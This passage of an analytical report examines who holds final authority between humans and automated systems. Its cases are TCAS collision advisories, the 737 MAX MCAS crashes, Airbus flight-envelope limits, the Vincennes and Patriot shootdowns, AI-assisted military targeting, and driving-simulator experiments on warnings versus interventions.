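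Under the same rule, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. Responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the crew has resumed its cleared path or is doing so with new instructions. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the pilot's report. ICAO warns that controllers may contradict an advisory without knowing it, as happened at Überlingen.

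TCAS has priority because it has newer information than controllers and receives the orders given by the other aircraft's computer. TCAS updates every second, while ground radar takes 4 to 10 seconds, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). The Zurich controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that they have no better basis for making it than TCAS. This is narrower than claiming that computers make better decisions than controllers, who still do nearly all the work of keeping aircraft apart.

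### How often pilots follow TCAS

Pilots still often fail to follow the rule properly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. For 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed with what TCAS had ordered, where the data allowed.

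| Standard | Followed after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Required vertical speed reached | 38% | 55% |
| Allowing for reaction time and acceleration | 55% | 54% |

The first standard is too strict at eight seconds for aircraft that have to change direction. Pilots are expected to react within 5 seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity, which changes their vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute by the eighth second. A pilot who responds exactly like that when told to descend from a climb of 1,000 feet per minute is by then descending at only about 450. The order is normally for 1,500, so the pilot fails the test. By the second, fairer standard, another 31% of pilots were going the right way too slowly after eight seconds. The remaining 14% did nothing, went the wrong way or overdid it.

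International federations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, which cites a finding that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the one TCAS ordered. That figure comes from a strict scoring method, which Michalski and Drozdowski think may overcount opposite responses. A likely reason is that it counts pilots told to stop climbing as disobeying until the aircraft has levelled off. By their second method, about 5% of responses to orders to climb or descend, like those at Überlingen, were opposite. But by either method, no more than a third of pilots followed those orders correctly.

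A 5% rate is still a problem when two crews have to cooperate. If each crew has an independent 5% chance of going the wrong way, exactly one of them will go the wrong way in nearly one in ten encounters. Most of these encounters won't end in a collision, because the aircraft may pass to one side of each other. In one case that Learmount describes, a Boeing 767 crew climbed as a controller had instructed, although TCAS had ordered them to descend, while an Airbus A319 crew obeyed its TCAS order to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

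According to EUROCONTROL, pilots respond wrongly to TCAS orders because they misread the display, misunderstand the spoken order, give priority to the controller, or think they can see the other aircraft and will miss it. They may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or at one whose crew is about to follow its own TCAS order. EASA (2013), the European aviation regulator, warned that crews can read some airlines' manuals as permission to disregard a TCAS order based on what they see. But sight can't explain every wrong response, because compliance with climb orders was no better above 29,000 feet, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, than near the ground.

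Many advisories also seem unnecessary to the crew. About 65% of those in the radar study were orders to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height. The crew knows that the autopilot will level off there, but TCAS doesn't take this into account. The crew may still be wrong to ignore the advisory, because EUROCONTROL says that only later analysis of the data can reliably show whether it was needed.

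Pilots also get little practice in real encounters. The study recorded 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years. Training doesn't fully make up for this. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of EUROCONTROL's research on pilots, reports that training covers advisories to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude only around 30% of the time.

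Pilots rarely switch TCAS off, however. Over two weeks, only about 0.6% of airline flights were recorded spending more than five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no orders, and Michalski and Drozdowski attribute most of these cases to mistakes in selecting the mode. F-16 squadrons that distrusted Auto-GCAS revoked its authority before takeoff, whereas airline pilots leave TCAS on but often don't follow its orders. The delegation of authority is therefore less stable than the number of working systems suggests.

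### Letting the autopilot follow the order

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot, which reduces the need for pilots to cooperate in the moment. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it. The pilot can also fly the manoeuvre manually, using the display guidance. EUROCONTROL lists the function as standard on the A350 and A380, on A330s built since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had it in operation.

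This changes TCAS from a system that gives orders into one that acts unless the pilot intervenes. It removes the delay caused by surprise and misreading, but pilots who think an advisory is unnecessary can still disconnect the autopilot. Airbus has a second function to reduce such advisories. After a traffic warning, it slows the aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude, which makes TCAS less likely to predict a collision.

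Automation may help more with some manoeuvres than others. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots fully complied in 68% of experimental runs. An automatic response raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during climbs through the other aircraft's height. Training also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

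### How one sensor defeated two 737 crews

In the 737 MAX crashes, unlike at Überlingen, the crews were right to oppose the machine. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift its nose in some conditions close to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would meet the rules on how the controls must feel as it approaches a stall. MCAS was fixed-rule automation that worked when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

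The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. Pilots could stop it and move the stabiliser back with thumb switches on the control column. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted automatic nose-down movement on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Pilots could end the cycle only by extending the flaps, engaging the autopilot if it would engage, or cutting electrical power to the stabiliser and turning a wheel by hand.

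Each activation of MCAS was soft, since the pilot could override it, but the system could keep activating indefinitely. The pilots had the authority to switch off the stabiliser motor, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, so they did not know about the system that might make this necessary.

On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, but the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Their maintenance report left out that step and the continuous stall warning. The next morning, a different captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived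 into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

In November 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration reminded crews of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down before the crew cut the power to it. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

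Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the tests behind this assumption because Boeing had simulated the movement on its own, without the stall warning and the conflicting speed and height readings that a faulty sensor could also cause. The pilots were the backup for the sensor, but the real fault also set off several misleading alarms, which made it harder for them to diagnose a system they had never heard of.

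The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. The US regulator approved these changes in November 2020 and required new training, including simulator time.

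### Hard and soft limits in service

MCAS was out of keeping with Boeing's long-held view that the pilot should have the last word. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls get heavier as the pilot approaches a limit on speed or bank, but the pilot can exceed the limit by using more force. Boeing reasons that designers can't foresee every emergency. On Airbus's electronically controlled airliners, from the A320 onwards, the pilot in normal operation can't bank beyond 67 degrees, exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up, or raise the nose far enough to stall. Airbus reasons that these limits let a frightened pilot pull the control fully back and get close to the best performance the aircraft can safely give, without having to judge how hard to pull.

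A January 2009 accident illustrates the arguments for and against hard limits. After birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320, the captain ditched in the Hudson River and everyone survived. US investigators found that the protections let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but that the software also limited how far the nose rose in response to his last inputs before touchdown. The accident does not show whether he would have done better or worse in an aircraft with soft limits.

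Hard limits also depend on accurate data. In October 2008, one of three data units on a Qantas A330 sent the flight-control computers false spikes in the wing's angle to the airflow, and the computers twice pushed the nose down. The captain's first pull on the control had no effect. Australian investigators counted at least 110 injured passengers. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same reading during a climb. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The crew recovered and later switched off a data unit so that the protection would disengage. Comparing three sensors is safer than relying on one, as MCAS did, but the comparison fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way.

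Airbus aircraft drop some of the protections when their computers detect bad data. This happened to Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in June 2009, after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its protection against stalling, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Critics of hard limits argue that pilots who rely on them lose the habit of avoiding a stall themselves. The accident is consistent with that, but pilots of aircraft without hard limits have also held the nose up in a stall.

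Comparing the two makers' overall safety records doesn't settle the question either. Their aircraft differ in age, routes, crew training and much else besides the limits, and fatal accidents are now very rare. Suppose one design averages one loss-of-control accident per 10 million flights and the other averages two. After 50 million flights each, the expected totals are 5 and 10. Two equally safe designs would often differ by that much by chance, so even a twofold difference in safety could remain uncertain for years.

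### What accident reports can establish

Accident reports are best at establishing the sequence of events. Recorders can show to the second when a machine acted, when the crew responded and what information each had received. Investigators can calculate whether another response would have worked, and they can find conflicts between rules, as the BFU did. They are less able to explain decisions by people who died, so the Tupolev commander's reasons remain uncertain.

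Official investigators can disagree about which facts matter most. Ethiopia's 2022 final report attributed the MAX crash to MCAS. The American and French agencies agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at takeoff thrust. Analyses can also differ in scope. *Final Report*, a University of Glasgow reanalysis of Überlingen, found minor inconsistencies in the English text and looked more broadly at what shaped the controller's dealings with the crews and neighbouring control centres.

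The larger problem is that reports cover the flights that went wrong. The Lion Air crew that overcame MCAS the evening before the crash became well known only because the next crew failed to do so. If all such flights were publicized as widely, people could estimate how often pilots save an aircraft from its software. Crash reports also can't show how often TCAS orders prevent collisions, because a successful order usually leaves no accident to investigate.

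This selection can make the party with the final say look like the worse judge. Suppose that pilots and a machine disagree 1,000 times and each side is right half the time. If the pilots get their way 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, they will wrongly prevail 475 times and the machine will wrongly prevail 25 times. If each of these 500 errors causes an accident, 95% of the accident reports will describe a pilot who wrongly overruled the machine, even though the two were equally good judges. If the machine had the final say just as often, the proportions would reverse.

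Routine data on every encounter, such as those in the radar study of TCAS, avoid most but not all of this bias. TCAS ends an advisory once the danger has passed, so advisories that pilots obey promptly tend to be short. A sample of long advisories therefore probably overrepresents disobedience. This may partly explain why pilots met the strict standard in only 14% of climb orders that lasted at least 16 seconds, compared with 22% of those that lasted at least 8 seconds.

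## Air-defence and targeting crews in combat

Air-defence crews sometimes have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. Like airline pilots, they may have to choose between what a machine indicates and what they believe, but they also have to allow for an enemy who is trying to deceive them. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though its correct altitude was available on their consoles. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews destroyed two friendly jets after accepting false information from their consoles. The automation in both cases followed fixed rules.

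### Who can start and stop an engagement

An Aegis captain approves firing rules in advance and chooses whether to allow automatic fire. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ships' technical manuals, describes in general terms how crews enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automatic reactions to threats.

Commanders can authorize a weapon to fire automatically before it is ready to fire. A Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a state in which the firing devices are installed and the commander may allow automatic engagement. Operators must still take a few more steps before anything can launch.

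The Vincennes had a similar arrangement for its Phalanx guns, which defend a ship at close range and can pick targets and fire by themselves. On the day of the shootdown, one of the two was out of order. The other was in automatic anti-air mode, but the crew had set it to "hold fire".

People fired the missiles that hit the airliner. Aegis supplied them with information but did not overrule any of them. The captain told the task force commander, who was on another ship, that he intended to fire. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The captain later turned a firing key. The sailor in charge of the missile system asked the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm the order aloud, then pressed the button that authorised firing.

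### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew almost directly towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

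Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded radar and computer data and which buttons many of the operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two closest advisers did at their consoles.

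Much of the confusion was about identification friend or foe (IFF). In this system, a ship queries an aircraft's transponder by radio, and the transponder replies in one or more modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, while any aircraft can use Mode III.

| Time (GMT) | What the system held | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 nautical miles away, replying in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; others think they hear of a fighter taking off |
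| 06:50 | Mode III only; climbing through about 6,000 feet | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters; another operator labels the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:52 | Climbing through about 9,000 feet | Some crew members later recall a descent; the captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | Climbing from about 11,000 to 12,000 feet | The tactical information coordinator starts to report that it is descending |
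| 06:54 | Almost 13,000 feet at launch, 13,500 at impact | Several crew members later recall about 7,800 feet |

The Mode II report probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner for almost 90 seconds as it left Bandar Abbas. His query equipment didn't follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it kept checking for replies near the runway while the airliner flew towards the ship. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and the inquiry concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied.

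The inquiry could not fully explain the reports of a descent. It suggested that the coordinator might have read out the falling range in a way that others mistook for altitude, or might have confused the two himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort information to fit it. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking. He reported on it in every gap on the internal voice circuit, and was shouting by the end.

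Other people on the ship were using the correct altitude. Their radio warnings to the aircraft gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the system's readings. Shortly after these warnings, other sailors told the captain that the aircraft was descending.

The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain watched showed an aircraft's position, course and label, but not its current altitude. The captain was also following the gun battle. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks.

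The captain's adviser asked to engage the aircraft at 20 miles, but the captain waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. An officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain made the final decision as the aircraft came within about ten miles, less than four minutes after he had first learned of it.

The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless. The Sides was about 18 miles away, and its crew saw the aircraft climbing. The captain based his judgement on the aircraft's path past his ship, the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and earlier flights. Two of his crew thought the aircraft was an airliner. This shows that a crew could interpret the data correctly at the time, but the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not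 heading straight for it.

The crew's memories also influenced the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the aircraft was diving at over 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing at a lower speed inside the corridor. It also found that one crew member's memory of the aircraft at 7,800 feet came from the altitude of the wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit.

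Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive, since the aircraft was still closing, had not answered the warnings and could have attacked from its true height. He also noted that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for not checking, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

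### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Iran Air Flight 655 transmitted the correct civilian code, but a Mode III reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. Some later accounts can give the impression that the USS *Vincennes*'s computer had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew ignored the identification. For example, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an organisation that collects diplomats' oral histories, says the aircraft was transmitting "the correct civilian 'squawk' code".

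The inquiry may have encouraged the confusion, because its glossary defines Mode III simply as "civilian aircraft". But its opinions call Mode III the least reliable mode for identification because every aircraft can send it. US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use all the modes and sometimes fly along commercial routes. Snopes also describes Mode III as common to military and civilian aircraft.

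Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not even judge the size of a contact. Operators had entered both of the contact's labels in the system, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then F-14.

Aegis had an accurate height for the aircraft and an ambiguous transponder reply. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied only on the system's information, he "might not have engaged". This supports the system's measurements, but it doesn't show that automatic fire would have been safer. That would depend on the rules loaded at the time, and the section on combat-system doctrine is blank in the public version of the inquiry. Under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship, Aegis could have destroyed the airliner sooner.

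The equipment made two of the human errors easier to make. It required an operator to move the IFF query area by hand, and it did not show altitude on the large screens. The inquiry recommended that the Navy reconsider both features. News reports before the inquiry's release, such as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, had blamed the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned psychological tests for Aegis operators.

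### How Patriot came to fire automatically

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

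Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. In automatic mode, its operators had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

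When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because operators could not work through the steps of a ballistic missile engagement fast enough. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. He warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

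### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system showed it coming straight at the battery, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

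The classification criteria were too broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, rather than on those that Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's descent met the criteria, and its IFF didn't reply. The inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A correct reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. Another IFF mode could have provided a second check, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

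The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working without a full link to headquarters, not that the machine was acting alone.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016, for the think tank CNAS) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot and, in that respect, Patriot was only advising. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

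The American investigation was less critical of the crew and the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release from DVIDS, attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder and reports that the crew followed existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

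### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This gave people control over firing that they had lacked in automatic mode, but it was safe only if the person making the launchers ready knew that doing so would also fire them.

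On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, in preparation for an engagement. He either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker apparently found a US Navy F/A-18, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

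The official summary describes the first error differently. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an incoming missile. They also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but gave no details. Hawley's account does explain how an order to get ready became a launch. Scharre, who relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, wrote that it was still unclear why the missile hit the jet.

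An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the crew either. The crew still believed they had fired at a missile, so the power to abort was of little use to them.

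### Why a successful system killed friendly crews

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

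Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot made 11 engagements, of which 18% were mistakes. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot destroyed roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The share of mistakes was high because there were so few real targets. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. With only nine missiles, keeping the share to 1% would have required no more than one such mistake in about 450,000 flights.

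The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also criticised the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the weak links between air-defence units.

Those links failed in both directions. The board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Reporting in the AI Incident Database describes an F-16 pilot who found a radar targeting him and assumed it was Iraqi. It also quotes a journalist with a Patriot unit who watched operators trying to work out which missiles on their screens were real.

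After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval. No more missiles came, so the decision did no harm. A longer missile campaign would have shown how much harm the loss of automatic fire could do.

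Hawley objects more fundamentally to the assumption that a person at the console provides control. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still thought crews trained too briefly and left the job too soon. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

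He wants to keep automatic fire because a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once may be overwhelmed, and supervising every step too closely can be as dangerous as not supervising at all. He proposes that crews build trust in the system through experience of particular situations, including hard cases in which it is wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the military certify such systems before it awards contracts. It argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That argument fits Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode, but it fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because commanders could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing codes or waited for the communications equipment without redesigning anything.

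### When to believe the machine

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system indicated | A climbing aircraft replying in Mode III | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| Was it right? | Yes | No | No |
| What the crew did | Believed a fighter was descending towards the ship | Accepted the classification | Accepted the track |
| Who or what launched | The crew, on the captain's order | The crew | The system, once a launcher was ready |

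Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. As with airliner accidents, a few failures can't show whether crews more often trust the machine too much or too little.

The radar and the aircraft's own transponder both supported the measurement of Flight 655's height, whereas software produced the conclusion "anti-radiation missile" by comparing a flight path with a list of criteria. An operator has much better reason to doubt such a conclusion than a measurement, because a harmless object can meet the criteria even when every sensor works. A display that gives only the conclusion makes it hard to act on that doubt.

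The source of a second opinion also matters, and in both shootdowns the extra people added less protection than their number suggested. Three other crew members on the Vincennes supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a person to check the machine, but that person had been trained to agree with it and had little other information.

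In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Houthi forces had just launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the strike group, sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many causes, some systemic.

*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* makes a broader case for such weapons. Its evidence that they are effective and accurate includes decades of automatic defence by Phalanx and the fully autonomous mode of Israel's Iron Dome. Patriot's nine missile engagements support the claim of effectiveness. But accuracy depends heavily on what else is in the sky, so a good record against rockets is weak evidence of how the same rules would perform among thousands of friendly aircraft.

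### AI-assisted targeting and the 2026 Iran war

Other military software helps staff choose targets for planned strikes. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme of this kind, began in 2017 with AI that picked out objects in drone video. When such software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the software is advising, but it may still determine the outcome if the officer has no time or means to check the target.

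Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on the hearing, links this concern to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the war in which the United States conducted Operation Epic Fury. The testimony does not establish that AI selected the school.

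The error could have come from an outdated intelligence file, a wrong coordinate, the weapon itself or a commander's decision, with or without AI. Proof that the military was using Maven would therefore not be enough to attribute the error to the software. Investigators would also need to know what the system proposed, what data it used, what the approving officer saw and whether anyone changed the target afterwards. The Vincennes inquiry could separate the machine's data from the crew's beliefs only because the ship's tapes had been kept.

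The number of approvals in a day is also a poor guide without the number of people approving them. If 20 officers each work 12 hours a day and share 1,000 proposed targets equally, they have about 14 minutes for each target. If software raises the number of targets to 5,000 with the same staff, they have less than three minutes. The officers still approve every strike, but they can no longer do the same checks.

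The captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes to decide because an aircraft was approaching his ship. There is no such deadline for striking a building that has stood in the same place for years. Some targets do move, and a commander may want to hit many at once before the enemy reacts, but in a planned campaign the attacker usually sets the pace. The need for speed justifies automatic missile defence, but it is a much weaker argument for automating strikes on fixed targets, where there is more reason to take the few minutes needed to look for a school.

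### Has a machine commanded people?

None of these systems had command over people. Aegis and Patriot controlled parts of an engagement within rules that people had chosen. The captain of the Vincennes kept command even while his crew was giving him wrong information, and the Air Force showed its authority over Patriot by revoking the batteries' permission to fire.

In 2024, press reports described an "AI commander" that Chinese military researchers had built in a laboratory to direct virtual forces in simulated battles. Within the simulation, the program makes the decisions of a senior commander. The reports are evidence of research into machine command, but they do not show that any military unit has taken orders from a machine. A simulation can test whether a program chooses good plans, but not whether soldiers would obey it or who would answer for the deaths if they did.

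Ordinary aviation arguably comes closer in one respect to giving a machine authority over people, because real pilots must obey TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. But each TCAS instruction covers a single manoeuvre for a few seconds, and people decided beforehand that its only aim would be to avoid a collision.

Formal command may matter less if commanders stop forming their own judgements. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write that most defence doctrine treats AI as a way to speed up planning and support decisions. They argue that relying on AI also changes commanders, because officers develop judgement by making uncertain decisions themselves. They also worry that widely shared AI models would make different headquarters miss the same things, and that officers would not see the political choices built into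 the software they use.

Their remedies include written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, exercises in which staff challenge the AI's advice, and a way to keep working without it. The Patriot crews' experience supports the general concern, since years of instruction to trust the system left them poorly prepared to question it. But those crews were following fixed rules under extreme time pressure, so the two shootdowns do not show whether generals with days to plan would lose their judgement in the same way.

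## Experiments on when people follow or overrule a machine

Investigators of accidents and shootdowns study a few crews in situations that nobody can repeat. In an experiment, researchers can put many people through the same situation and change one thing at a time, such as whether a machine warns them or takes the controls. Experiments are less realistic, however, because people in a simulator know they aren't in danger. Most of these experiments also tested only advice, which people could ignore. The exceptions are driving-simulator experiments in Japan in which the machine could overrule the driver.

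### Helping drivers and blocking them

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared warnings with automatic interventions in a moving driving simulator. The automation followed fixed rules. An earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Ten students aged 21 to 24, all regular drivers, kept to about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway. Every three seconds they also had to add two numbers aloud, which left them less able to follow the traffic.

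In one test, a lane closure made drivers change lanes while a faster car approached in their blind spot. The computer either gave a spoken warning or applied a hard protection, cancelling the driver's steering and keeping the car in its lane. In another test, a car cut in ahead and braked sharply, and the computer either gave a warning or applied the brakes. Each driver faced each danger twice with no help, twice with warnings and twice with interventions.

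| Danger | Crashes with no help | Crashes with a warning | Crashes when the computer intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The drivers rated how effective and acceptable each kind of help was on a ten-point scale. They rated blocked steering significantly less acceptable than a warning (*p* = 0.018), but the two did not differ significantly in rated effectiveness. Automatic braking and a warning did not differ significantly on either rating.

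Inagaki and Sheridan later conjectured from this research that people can accept a machine that does what they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (2008), Inagaki treats these as two kinds of authority and regards only the authority to block people as controversial.

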